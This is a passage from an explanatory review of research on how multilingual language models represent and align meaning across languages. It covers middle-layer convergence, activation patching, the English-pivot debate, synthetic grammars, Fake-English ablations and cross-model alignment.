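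The tests may also have leaked into the training data. In *Nsanku*, Moore, Owusu and colleagues (2026) had 19 models translate between English and 43 Ghanaian languages, 42 of which had never been in a major translation benchmark. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 24.6 BLEU, but the test sentences came from a public Bible website, so some of that score may reflect memorisation. When translating into English, a model could recognise a verse from a few names and reproduce the English version from memory. Siwu, a small language, had the highest average score across models, ahead of the widely spoken Twi, so the amount of text in a language does not fully explain the scores.

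Chen and Jumelet's sentence pairs have a similar weakness. The grammatical sentences come from a public collection of annotated text, and a program created the ungrammatical ones. A model that had memorised the originals would score them higher even if it had learned no grammar. This matters most for ancient languages such as Gothic and Hittite, of which little text survives.

A simple way to check whether a model has already seen a language is to test it without supporting material. A high score reveals earlier exposure, but a low score does not rule it out, because the model may have learned something that helps only once it has a dictionary. Zhang and colleagues had more control over exposure because they pretrained their models from scratch on a known corpus. That is expensive for large models, and web pages collected as English can still contain some French. Ciphers give the best assurance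 that the language is new to the model, but they do so by removing the recognisable words that make many real languages easier to learn.

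## Why are translations most alike in a model's middle layers?

A language model's first layers have to process the words of a particular language, and its last layers have to produce them. The middle layers are less constrained by the particular language, and translated sentences have the most similar vectors there. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) traces this in Llama 3 8B, using 1,000 questions in each of five languages. Each language's vectors start in a separate region, and the regions converge towards the middle layers, though those for Japanese and Korean never fully merge with the others.

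Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found the same profile in features, which are recurring patterns in a model's activity that a second network learns to pick out. They scored each feature from 0 for responding to only one language to 1 for responding equally to English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. In their 12-layer models, scores were low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell towards the output. A four-layer model showed no such rise, so the pattern may appear only in models with enough layers.

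### Transplanting a concept

Similar vectors could be a by-product that the model never uses. Researchers test whether it uses them with activation patching, which means copying a vector from one run of the model into another and seeing how the output changes.

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B two translation prompts. One asked it to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the other asked it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They took the vector at the last token of the first prompt from one layer and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed the second prompt. The model's answer depended on which layer they used.

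| Layer of the transplant | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

By layer 12, the last position already holds the output language but not yet the concept. The concept is available earlier at the position of the word to be translated, and the model then transfers it to the last position.

Two explanations fit these results. The model might represent "book" separately from any language, or it might represent a specifically German "book" and translate it using a mechanism specific to that language pair. To distinguish between them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for "book" from prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and put the average in place of "lemon" in the French–Chinese prompt. If concept and language were inseparable, the average should have been incoherent. Instead,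 the model produced the Chinese word for "book", with a higher probability than when the vectors came from a single prompt. Six other models gave similar results, including one with 70 billion parameters.

This is good evidence of alignment, at least for simple nouns, but it doesn't imply language-invariance. If all of a language's vectors are shifted by a fixed amount, as in the shifted layout of cats and dogs, the average across languages is the concept plus an average shift, and the model can still recover the concept. Dumas and colleagues did not test concepts that belong to one language, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods.

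In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on 26 snapshots of EuroLLM-1.7B saved during pretraining. From early in training, the model translated at least as well from transplanted averages as from the word itself for most language pairs. They found no sign of a long earlier stage in which each language had its own concepts. However, languages differed in how well they connected to the shared concepts. Transplants helped most when the output was English, less when it was Chinese and least when it was Russian. English made up half of the text for most of training, while Chinese made up 3–4% and Russian 2–3%.

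Körner and colleagues also had native speakers check the answers. Some of the apparent improvement from averaging is a change in which sense of an ambiguous word the model translates. For example, French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The model translated it as "avocado" when given the French word, but as "attorney", the expected answer, when given the average, because other languages use different words for the two meanings.

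Word order also seems to be separable from language and meaning. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) starts with a prompt to translate "I saw the green car" into French, which puts the noun before the adjective, and transplants vectors from a prompt to translate "I saw the red chair" into Dutch, which puts the adjective first. With transplants from layer 14 of Llama 3 8B, the model wrote *verte* (French for "green"), so it had adopted Dutch word order while still writing French. With transplants from layer 17 it wrote *groene* (Dutch for "green"), and from layer 19 *rode* (Dutch for "red"). Word order changed first, then language, then meaning in eight of nine combinations of model and sentence type, although the effect on word order alone was usually modest.

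Transplants also work on steps of reasoning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses many of the same features when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In 2025, researchers suppressed its features for "opposite" and inserted features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. The researchers could also replace "small" with "hot", or change the output language, without changing the rest of the computation. The synonym edit needed six times the features' normal strength, which suggests that the features they identified are only part of the mechanism.

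### Is the shared space English?

Wendler and colleagues examined Llama 2 in 2024 with the logit lens, which converts a vector from a middle layer into a word. It does this by applying the model's final step for turning vectors into words. When Llama 2 translated from French into Chinese, the English word appeared first and the Chinese word only in later layers. English made up 89% of Llama 2's training text, according to *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025), so one explanation was that the model translates everything into English internally.

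Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that models make their main decisions in a space centred on English. They had four models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the layers before the model produced the word. In Mandarin, it did for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, the least multilingual of the four, and for 41% in Aya 23 35B, trained on 23 languages. In Aya and Llama 3.1, nouns and verbs often passed through English, while words such as "the" rarely did.

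Schut and colleagues also intervened on the model by adding a vector for a topic, such as animals, to push it towards mentioning that topic. Vectors calculated from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. This is stronger evidence than the logit lens, but a model trained on far more English may simply have a cleaner vector for each topic in English.

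Körner and colleagues found that vectors from an English word-copying task were the best ones to transplant early in training when the output was English. When the output was Chinese or Russian, they did no better than averages over other languages, and sometimes worse. If every translation had to pass through English, the English vectors should have had an advantage for Chinese and Russian too.

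A shared space can also form without English in the training data. Harrasse and colleagues trained a model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, and its features became shared across languages and then language-specific again in the same way. Sharing peaked at layers five and six. *Separating Syntax from Language* finds English words in the middle layers of Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, but not in mGPT, a smaller model trained on a balanced mix of languages.

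Part of the disagreement comes from the tests researchers use. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied two tests to the same vectors. The first, the logit lens, decodes text from a middle layer and identifies its language. The second compares a new vector with the usual position of each language's vectors in that layer to find which language it most resembles. On exam questions in ten languages, none of them English, the logit lens gave English much more weight than the position test did. The two tests also seldom agreed on the dominant language at any stage in the training of two models.

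Both results can be right. A vector can lie among the French vectors and still yield an English word, because the final step has been trained more on producing English. Bayazit and colleagues point out that nobody knows the true "internal language", so their comparison cannot show which test is better.

Models therefore don't need English as a pivot, but many do favour it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, the shared features for "large" are often connected more strongly to the English word than to its equivalents in other languages. This makes English the default output of a multilingual representation, but it doesn't show that the model translates into English before it reasons.

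### Two languages with the same upper rules

Similarity peaks halfway through the network even without English, so a preference for English cannot explain it. Doshi and colleagues derive the peak by assuming that sentences have a hierarchy, in which rules turn abstract content at the top step by step into words at the bottom. They also assume that languages share the upper rules but not the lower ones.

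A toy version has two levels, ideas and words. Every sentence expresses two ideas, and each idea takes two words. If the first idea is RAIN, the second is equally likely to be MUD or COAT. If the first is SUN, the second is some other idea. Both languages follow these rules but express the ideas in different words.

| Idea | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| RAIN | ba di | zu ke |
| SUN | ba so | vi ke |
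| MUD | ne ru | fa mi |
| COAT | ne ti or po ti, equally often | wi mi |

A sentence and its translation have the same tree down to the ideas, and differ only in the last row:

```
                 sentence
               /          \
           RAIN            MUD          both languages
          /    \          /    \
        ba      di      ne      ru      language A
        zu      ke      fa      mi      language B
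```

Suppose a model has read "ba di" and has to predict the third word. The best possible prediction takes three steps.

| Step | After "ba di" in A | After "zu ke" in B |
|---|---|---|
| Up, from words to idea | RAIN | RAIN |
| Across the top, to the next idea | MUD ½, COAT ½ | MUD ½, COAT ½ |
| Down, from idea to word | ne ¾, po ¼ | fa ½, wi ½ |

The first and last steps need the rules of the particular language. The middle step uses only shared rules and gives the same result in both languages.

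The general method is called belief propagation. Each point in the tree gets a list of probabilities, or beliefs, for the symbols that might be there. If b stands for a symbol and x and y for the two symbols below it, the upward belief is

up(b) ∝ Σ p(b → x y) · up(x) · up(y),

where p is the probability of the rule and the sum runs over all the rules for b. A word the model has read has belief 1, its alternatives have 0, and words still to come have equal beliefs. After "ba" alone, RAIN and SUN are therefore equally likely, and "di" then rules out SUN. On the way down, the belief in a symbol x combines the belief in its parent with what is known about its neighbour y:

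down(x) ∝ Σ p(b → x y) · down(b) · up(y).

At the bottom, this gives the exact probability of each possible next word. In the example, the probability of "ne" is ½ (through MUD) plus ½ × ½ (through COAT), or ¾.

For a tree with L levels of rules, the method takes L − 1 steps up and L steps down. Doshi and colleagues imagine a network that performs one step per layer. Its early layers contain beliefs about language-specific symbols, its middle layers add beliefs about shared ones, and its late layers turn these back into words. Translations are therefore most alike in the middle layers. They are never identical there, because the network must keep many of its beliefs about words and other low-level symbols for the steps down.

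### Related languages, small data and rare languages

Doshi and colleagues compared this ideal network with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained eight-layer transformers on synthetic 16-word sentences. The trees had four levels, with 16 symbols at each level and four rules per symbol. The two languages differed in the lowest one, two or three levels.

To measure similarity, they took each sentence's nearest neighbour in language A and ranked how close that neighbour's translation was to the sentence's own translation in language B, compared with the other sentences. A rank of 1 means it is also the nearest in B. The "information imbalance" is twice the average rank divided by the number of sentences. It is close to 0 when neighbours match and about 1 when they are unrelated. With the 2,048 sentences they used, an average rank of 100 gives about 0.1.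 Researchers disagree about which similarity measures to trust, but a second measure, which compares the ten nearest neighbours, showed the same trends.

The trained transformers had the predicted profile, with the greatest similarity in the middle layers. A linear formula could also recover the beliefs of the ideal network from the transformers' vectors at roughly the expected depths, which is more direct evidence that they had learned something like belief propagation. The theory makes three further predictions:

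- **Related languages** should be more similar, because they share more levels. The middle layers were most alike when only the lowest level differed and least alike when three levels did.
- **Small data** should prevent similarity. Networks learn these grammars from the bottom up, so with few sentences they know only language-specific rules. Similarity appeared once there was enough data to learn the first shared level, and then strengthened.
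- **Rare languages** should be less similar to common ones, because the network learns fewer levels of their grammar. With the total amount of text fixed, similarity fell steadily as one language's share shrank.

In a real model, the information imbalance between English and another language also falls as that language's presence online grows, but more slowly than in the synthetic experiment. It follows roughly a power law with exponent 0.2, compared with about 0.5 in the synthetic experiment. Cutting a language's share to a tenth would therefore raise the imbalance by only about 60% in the real model, but would roughly triple it in the synthetic one. However, online presence is only a rough stand-in for a language's share of the training text.

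The position of the peak depends on the training data as well as the shared hierarchy. When all trees had the same shape and no sentence mixed the languages, the transformers learned a shortcut. They computed the beliefs on the way up and then did the whole downward pass in the final layer, so similarity was greatest just before the output. The main experiments avoided this by mixing the languages in 10% of places. The peak was also at intermediate layers in another experiment, where each symbol could have two or three children and the network had to infer which words belonged together. Natural sentences also vary in shape, so Doshi and colleagues expect real models to need the full downward pass.

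The same argument should apply to any two ways of writing the same content. Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, expressed 18 reasoning problems, such as finding a greatest common divisor, in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and structured steps. In five models, the correlation between a vector's position and the type of problem was strongest in the middle layers, at 0.10 to 0.20. Correlations with the form of the text peaked at 0.43 to 0.53, so position was more strongly correlated with form even in those layers. Still, a classifier trained on one form could identify the problem in another with a peak accuracy of 33% to 60%, depending on the model, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

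### Similar but not aligned

In the ideal network, the two languages can be geometrically similar without being aligned at all. Suppose a layer has four coordinates and uses the first two for language A and the last two for language B:

| Idea | Vector in A | Vector in B |
|---|---|---|
| RAIN | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| SUN | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

The distance between RAIN and SUN is the same in both languages, but a readout fitted on language A receives only zeros from language B. Even two transformers trained separately, one on each language, had geometrically similar middle layers, although they had no common coordinates in which those layers could be aligned.

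Doshi and colleagues tested for alignment by fitting a linear readout for a shared symbol on language A and applying it unchanged to language B. The result depended on code-switching during training, in which, with probability c, they replaced each part of a sentence below the shared levels with its wording in the other language. In the toy example, "ba di ne ru" might become "ba di fa mi".

With c = 0, adding more text made the languages geometrically similar but never substantially aligned. With c above zero, alignment appeared once there was enough text, and the amount needed followed

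number of training sentences ∝ 1/c.

This is because the network learns common coordinates from wordings that occur together, such as "ba di" with both "ne ru" and "fa mi". The number of mixed combinations in training is proportional to c times the number of sentences, so if c falls from 10% to 1%, the network needs ten times as many sentences to get the same number of mixed combinations. At c = 0 there are none, and the data provide no basis for matching up the coordinates one way rather than another.

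The transplants of averaged concepts show that real models are aligned to a considerable degree. The theory suggests that sentences mixing languages, known as code-switching, are one cause, and Doshi and colleagues recommend adding such sentences for languages with little text. But because the synthetic languages share no words, the experiment cannot show that code-switching is the only cause of alignment in natural text.

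### Subtracting what a layer inherits

The theory also led to a prediction that nobody had tested. If the middle layers mix shared content with older, language-specific beliefs, removing those beliefs should make translations look more alike.

Doshi and colleagues fit a linear formula that predicts each token's vector at one layer from its vector at the layer before. They subtract this prediction from the actual vector and call the remainder "layerwise novelty". The formula can easily reproduce beliefs that the network has carried over. It is worse at predicting new beliefs, because the network computes these by multiplying old ones together, as in the equation for up(b). The remainder should therefore consist mostly of newly computed, more abstract content.

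Up to the middle layers, the remainders in the synthetic languages were more similar across languages than the full vectors were. In later layers they were less similar, because the shared content is also carried over by then, so the subtraction removes it.

The test on pretrained models used Mistral 7B and OLMo 3 7B, with sentences from the European Parliament in English and either Romanian or Polish. In most layers, the remainders had a lower information imbalance than the full vectors. A third model and two more languages, German and Finnish, gave generally similar results at intermediate layers. Subtracting the previous layer's vector without fitting a formula lowered the imbalance less consistently.

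The theory correctly predicted something that was not already known. This result supports the idea that models carry surface details forward while they compute shared content. It is weaker evidence for the tree of rules, because any theory in which surface details persist through the layers might make the same prediction.

### What the synthetic grammars leave out

In the synthetic languages, each string of words corresponds to only one idea, so none is ambiguous like French *avocat* ("lawyer" or "avocado"). Every idea also exists in both languages, so the grammars cannot show what happens to a concept like *Waldeinsamkeit*, or to a distinction such as French *tu* and *vous* that English does not make.

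All the rules for a symbol are equally likely, whereas some words in real languages are thousands of times more common than others. Word frequency matters for the shared concepts too. Körner and colleagues found that transplants into English prompts failed more often for rarer words and almost never worked for some of the rarest.

The two synthetic languages put their shared parts in the same order, so only the parts below the split can differ in word order. Real languages can differ much higher up. Japanese, for example, puts the verb at the end of the clause. The synthetic languages also express the same ideas with the same frequency, so they lack the differences in subject matter that force errors in Zhao and colleagues' theorem.

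Finally, the synthetic transformers only continue a sentence, usually in the language it began in, and are never instructed to translate. The theory explains why shared content should be most prominent halfway through a network, but not what determines a model's output language, or why that language is set in Llama 2 before the concept reaches the last position.

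## What lines up meanings when two languages share no words?

"Paris" and "DNA" appear in both English and French text with the same meaning, and so do numbers and web addresses. When researchers found that multilingual BERT transfers skills between languages, these shared tokens were the obvious explanation. The model has a single vector for "Paris", so English and French sentences both train it, and this could also align the vectors of the surrounding words across the two languages.

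Pires and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2019, although one of their results fitted it poorly. They fine-tuned two models to find names, one pretrained only on English and the other, multilingual BERT, on many languages. The English model's transfer depended directly on how many tokens two languages shared, and was near zero between languages with different scripts. Multilingual BERT scored between 40% and 70% even when the languages shared almost no tokens.

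### Taking the shared words away

Within a year, four teams had removed the shared words. K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, created "Fake-English" by replacing every character of English Wikipedia with one that no other language uses. They pretrained a model on Fake-English and Spanish, then fine-tuned it in Fake-English to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On Spanish it was right 70.9% of the time, compared with 72.3% for a model trained on ordinary English and 33% for guessing. The loss was smaller for Hindi (0.5 points) and Russian (0.7 points).

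*Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (Wu, Conneau and colleagues, 2019) found a similar loss of about one point on the same test. Sharing layers mattered far more. When each language had its own word vectors and its own copy of the lowest six of eight layers, accuracy fell to 36% for Russian and 34% for Chinese.

Joint training was not essential either. Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, pretrained a model only on English, then froze its layers while training new word vectors on text in a second language alone. They also fine-tuned the model on an English task. When they swapped in the new vectors, the model could do the task in the second language. Accuracy averaged 67.8% over 15 languages including English, and 70.0% after two refinements. Models trained on both languages together averaged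 71.1%.

These experiments left some links between the languages in place. The languages still shared special tokens, such as the one that marks a hidden word. In the jointly trained models, they also shared position vectors, which encode where each word stands in the sentence. BERT's training can also mix the languages slightly, because it selects 15% of tokens for the model to predict and replaces a tenth of those with random tokens from the combined vocabulary. With two vocabularies of equal size, about 0.75% of all tokens would be random tokens from the other language.

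Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, removed these links too. They trained small models on the English New Testament and an exact copy of it in Fake-English. Their score, from 0 to 1, measures how often a word or sentence is closest to its counterpart in the other language.

| Change to the model or text | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| No random words from the other language | 0.68 |
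| Separate special tokens | 0.66 |
| Much larger network | 0.58 |
| Separate position vectors | 0.30 |
| Different half of the text for each language | 0.25 |
| Separate special tokens and position vectors, no random foreign words | 0.12 |
| Much larger network with separate position vectors | 0.01 |
| Every Fake-English sentence reversed | 0.01 |

Dufter and Schütze suggest that a small network has to reuse its parameters for both languages, while a large one has enough parameters to model each language separately. This would explain why separate position vectors did so much more damage in the larger network.

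The result for reversed sentences is the most puzzling. Reversal keeps every word next to the same neighbours, so it should in principle still be possible to work out which words correspond. The model also predicted hidden words about as well as before, but its representations of the two languages no longer matched. The effect also appeared in real text, where reversing the German in pretraining cut English-to-German transfer from 57% to 41%.

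K and colleagues found that scrambling the word order during pretraining also reduced transfer, from 60% to 43% for Hindi. Some of that drop may reflect a worse model, since they pretrained it on scrambled sentences but fine-tuned it on sentences in normal order. They concluded that languages need "structural similarity", which they defined as similarity in everything except script. That definition is too broad to explain how a network could match the words for "two" in different languages when no text connects them.

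### Which numbers can be told apart?

In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank answer this question for a setting small enough to analyse completely. Their two languages describe arithmetic modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours numbered from 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. Each language has its own tokens for the numbers, the operations and the equals sign. A single one-layer network learns both languages, but every sum it trains on is written in just one of them.

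Whether the sums reveal what each token means is easier to see on a clock with five hours. Suppose we multiply every number by 3:

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New label | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The sum 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 3 + 1 = 4, which is also true, and every other sum stays true as well. Someone who sees only sums in the second language therefore cannot tell whether a token means 1 or 3.

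To count such relabelings for 113 numbers, let σ relabel the numbers being added and τ relabel the answers. The two can differ because the network has separate parameters for input and output tokens. Every sum stays true if

τ(a + b) = σ(a) + σ(b).

Setting b = 0 gives τ(a) = σ(a) + σ(0). Using this to replace τ(a + b) gives

σ(a + b) + σ(0) = σ(a) + σ(b).

So the function g(x) = σ(x) − σ(0) satisfies g(a + b) = g(a) + g(b). This means that g(2) is twice g(1), g(3) is three times g(1), and so on, so g only multiplies by a constant k. Writing δ for σ(0), we get

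σ(x) = kx + δ and τ(x) = kx + 2δ.

The multiplier k can be any of the 112 nonzero numbers and δ can be any of the 113 numbers, which gives 112 × 113 = 12,656 relabelings. Varying δ can move any answer to any other position, so addition doesn't let us identify any answer.

For subtraction, δ cancels, so τ(x) = kx relabels the answers. There are still 12,656 relabellings, but they all leave the answer 0 in place because a − a is always 0. If a language has both addition and subtraction, 2δ must be 0, which leaves only the 112 choices of k.

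With the maximum of two numbers, every number is identifiable. Since max(a, a) = a, σ and τ must be the same. If a is less than b, then max(a, b) = b, so σ(a) must be less than σ(b). The only relabelling of 113 numbers that preserves their order leaves every number unchanged.

### From identifiable to aligned

Riemenschneider and Frank trained networks on five combinations of operations and analysed 20 successful networks for each. For every answer, they averaged the network's final vectors in each language and subtracted that language's overall mean. They calculated the cosine between the two languages' vectors for the same answer, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. They also tested direct readout, which is how often the network's vector for a sum in one language gives the right answer when read through the other language's output tokens. Guessing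 would be right 0.9% of the time.

| Operations learned | Relabelings | Identifiable answers | Cosine, all answers | Cosine, zero | Direct readout, all answers | Direct readout, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 12,656 | none | 0.015 | 0.05 | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Addition, learned twice | 12,656 | none | 0.003 | −0.08 | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| Subtraction | 12,656 | zero | −0.008 | 0.91 | 1.8% | 77.5% |
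| Addition and subtraction | 112 | zero | 0.039 | 0.79 | 1.2% | 65.8% |
| Addition and maximum | 1 | all | 0.843 | 0.88 | 12.5% | 27.3% |

The cosine similarities closely match the theory's predictions. Learning subtraction aligned zero and hardly anything else, while learning the maximum aligned the numbers broadly. Learning addition a second time under a different name had little effect, so extra training examples alone do not explain the difference.

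Identifiability doesn't guarantee that a network will align its languages, since the network could learn a separate solution for each, but these networks did align them. Even with addition alone, the answers in both languages varied along nearly the same eight directions, with an overlap of 0.94 compared with 0.21 for random directions. Deleting the directions calculated from one language cut accuracy in the other by 99 percentage points.

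This suggests how alignment comes about. If both languages use the same machinery, the second language's numbers have to fit into it, and there are 12,656 ways to do that for addition but only one for the maximum. Riemenschneider and Frank do not show that the languages in a trained addition network differ by one of these relabelings, so the explanation goes slightly beyond their evidence.

A further experiment, which changed the network but kept the task the same, supports it. Within each language, the network had to use the same parameters for a number whether it was an input or an answer. This forces σ and τ to be equal, so δ must be 0 and zero can be identified from addition alone. Direct readout of zero rose to 86%, while the average for the other answers was 1.3%.

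Direct readout was much weaker than the cosines might suggest, at 12.5% for the networks that learned the maximum. One possible reason is that the cosines ignore a fixed shift between the languages, as in the shifted layout of cats and dogs, but that shift can change which output token scores highest. With 113 candidates, a modest error in direction can also give the wrong number the highest score.

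In nine of the 20 subtraction networks, zero carried over correctly between the languages in only one direction. In the other direction, the network gave the same wrong number for about 95% of the problems whose answer was zero.

Transfer followed the same pattern. Riemenschneider and Frank fine-tuned each network in one language to recognise whether an answer was 0, then tested it in the other language. They ran a separate test for whether the answer was 1. Guessing would score 50%.

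| Operations learned | Is the answer 0? | Is the answer 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 49% | 49% |
| Addition, learned twice | 49% | 55% |
| Subtraction | 85% | 49% |
| Addition and subtraction | 81% | 52% |
| Addition and maximum | 78% | 77% |

The results were similar when they froze the network and trained only the readout, so the differences were already present before fine-tuning.

Riemenschneider and Frank's results are limited because they kept only networks with at least 98% accuracy on new examples. They needed 72 attempts to get 20 such networks for addition and maximum, though most of the rejected ones narrowly missed the threshold. Words also have far more relations than the numbers in these experiments, and real text records those relations unevenly. They therefore expect rarely mentioned things, and languages with little text, to align less reliably.

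### Languages in separate models

If relations in the world can determine what words mean, models that share no parameters might still develop similar representations. Huh and colleagues proposed a general version of this idea in 2024. Their Platonic representation hypothesis is that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, converge towards a shared statistical model of reality. It predicts that an English model and a German model should organise their sentences in similar ways.

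Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* with nine models, each trained on about a gigabyte of text in a single language. The text for the non-English models was at most 0.1% English. They compared pairs of models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures from 0 to 1 how well the similarities among sentences in one model match those among their translations in the other. Rotating either model's vectors does not change the score.

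Similarity in the last layer, measured by CKA, averaged 0.78 across the 36 language pairs when translations were correctly matched and 0.17 when they were shuffled. English and German scored 0.82, while Chinese and Arabic scored 0.64. Differences in syntax predicted the score better than model quality did. Five larger models from different research groups, each in a different language, averaged 0.71 for matched translations and 0.18 for shuffled ones.

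These scores measure only geometric similarity. To align the models' coordinates, Zhou and colleagues fitted a rotation (or reflection) from one model's sentence vectors to the other's. On new sentences, the nearest vector was then the correct translation 89% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. More flexible maps brought the vectors closer together on average, but the nearest vector was the correct translation only about 81% of the time. Wu and colleagues had already reported in 2019 that rotations could align separately trained BERT models.

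Zhou and colleagues also tested whether one model could use the other's vectors. They ran the English model on a prompt such as "The capital of France is" and took its vectors for "France". They rotated these and inserted them into the German model in place of its vectors for another country. In 85% of cases, this made the German name for the inserted country's capital, such as Paris, more likely. The figure was 98% with vectors from the German model and about 50% with random vectors. Across five target languages, the rotated English vectors succeeded in 66% to 85% of cases.

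This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, because the rotation came from whole sentences and still worked for single words in a different task. But the success rate counts any increase in the right capital's probability, even if the model's top answer stays the same. Zhou and colleagues also chose the first layer to replace based on what gave the best results for each target language, which may raise the scores somewhat. With one fixed layer, the rotation from English to German still beat random vectors on all seven types of fact they tested, and clearly on the four with the most examples.

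Zhou and colleagues fitted the rotation using about 4,000 pairs of translated sentences. Their experiment therefore shows that the two models' representations have similar shapes, but the translations were used to work out how to match them up. This information is essential when a shape is symmetrical. For example, networks that learn modular addition typically place the numbers on circles, and turning a circle by one step gives the same shape with every number in the wrong place. Representations of natural language are probably much less regular, so one could perhaps find the right rotation from shape alone. Jha and colleagues (2025), cited by Riemenschneider and Frank, translated between the vector spaces of different text encoders without paired examples, but Zhou and colleagues did not try this for their language models.

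### Inflated similarity scores

Much of the original evidence for the Platonic hypothesis consists of similarity scores that rise as models get larger. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons these scores can rise even between unrelated representations.

Similarity scores between two models can rise by chance as the models get wider or deeper. Wider models have longer vectors, which offer more opportunities for chance correlations. For scores like CKA, the value expected by chance grows roughly in proportion to the vector length divided by the number of examples. Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons, while two 48-layer models give 2,304, so the best chance match tends to be higher for the deeper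 pair.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing between examples many times, recalculate the score each time, and set the zero point near the top of these chance scores. If a study reports the best of many layer pairs, they also take the best of the shuffled scores. After this correction, most of the convergence reported with global measures such as CKA disappeared. Similarity between local neighbourhoods survived, meaning that the same examples tended to be close together, though the distances between them did not match. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which things are near each other.

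Their reanalysis compares representations across different kinds of data, such as images and text, so it doesn't directly overturn results about languages. Zhou and colleagues' shuffled score of 0.17 shows the inflation, but the gap between 0.17 and 0.78 is too large for width or depth to explain. They compared models of the same size, layer by layer, and the shuffled translations used the same vectors. Their finding that similarity rises with training data is harder to interpret, because the models trained on 100 megabytes or more have about three times as many parameters as those trained on less. Comparisons within each model size still gave scores above the shuffled baseline, though.

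Neighbourhood measures have problems too. One popular measure counts how many of a sentence's nearest neighbours are the same in both representations. Doshi and colleagues, crediting Koepke and colleagues, note that its score depends on how many sentences researchers compare. With ten neighbours among 2,048 sentences, chance agreement is only about 0.5%. But adding sentences also changes which ones are nearest, and two models' representations may match on broad topics without matching on finer differences in meaning.

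Establishing alignment requires tests that use the vectors, such as transferring a readout or inserting vectors into another model. Even a perfect similarity measure would not be enough, as the mirrored layout of cats and dogs shows.

### Does alignment need mixed-language text?

In Doshi and colleagues' synthetic languages, alignment required code-switching. The arithmetic languages became aligned without it, so the two results appear to conflict.

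In principle, either mixed text or relations can line up the meanings, though mixed text links the languages directly and relations narrow down the possible matches. Suppose a network has learned addition in both languages and is then given a sum that adds a number from language A to the number b from language B, with the answer in A. The sum is correct only if σ(b) = b. Setting b = 0 gives δ = 0, and setting b = 1 then gives k = 1. Two mixed sums therefore rule out all 12,655 wrong relabelings, as the maximum does.

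It is harder to explain why relations were not enough in the synthetic grammars. Those grammars have 16 symbols at the level where the languages split, and the shared rules allow 64 of the 256 possible ordered pairs. Because the allowed pairs are random, the chance that swapping any two symbols would leave the list of pairs unchanged is less than 1 in 10,000, and more complicated rearrangements are even less likely to work. The shared symbols are therefore almost certainly identifiable without mixed sentences, but the networks still didn't align them. Reversed Fake-English is similar, since its text still contains enough information to match the words.

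Identifiability is therefore not enough, as Riemenschneider and Frank say. The network also has to use the same machinery for both languages, and the two studies' training setups differ in how strongly they favour this. The arithmetic networks had one layer and were trained with a strong penalty on large weights, which discourages learning everything twice. Doshi and colleagues used eight layers, with vectors four times as long and a penalty a hundred times weaker. They also analysed each network at the point where it best predicted new sentences, while Riemenschneider and Frank trained theirs for a fixed 50,000 steps. This difference could matter because, in Dufter and Schütze's experiments, the languages matched only late in training, when predictions had almost stopped improving.

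The frozen English model of Artetxe and colleagues supports this explanation. The second language has to use parameters trained on English, and skills transfer well even though training never deliberately mixes the two languages. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the languages share special tokens and Wikipedia articles in other languages often contain some English.

The two studies also measure alignment differently. Doshi and colleagues' readout test is closer to the direct readout that reached only 12.5% than to the cosine similarity of 0.843. The studies might disagree less if they used the same test.

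Researchers could settle the rest by training networks of several sizes on the synthetic grammars without code-switching, using both weak and strong penalties on large weights and continuing well after predictions stop improving. Half of the grammars would have ordinary random rules, and half would have symmetrical rules, so that swapping certain symbols leaves the language unchanged. If small, strongly penalised networks align the random grammars but not the interchangeable symbols of the symmetrical ones, relations are enough once a network is under pressure to use the same computations for both languages. If no network aligns either kind, code-switching must contribute something that relations cannot, at least for languages built from hierarchical rules.

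## Does adding languages use up a model's capacity?

All the languages in a multilingual model share one set of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Adding languages can improve performance, even in some languages outside the training data. But if the model stays the same size, adding more eventually lowers its performance in each language. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality.

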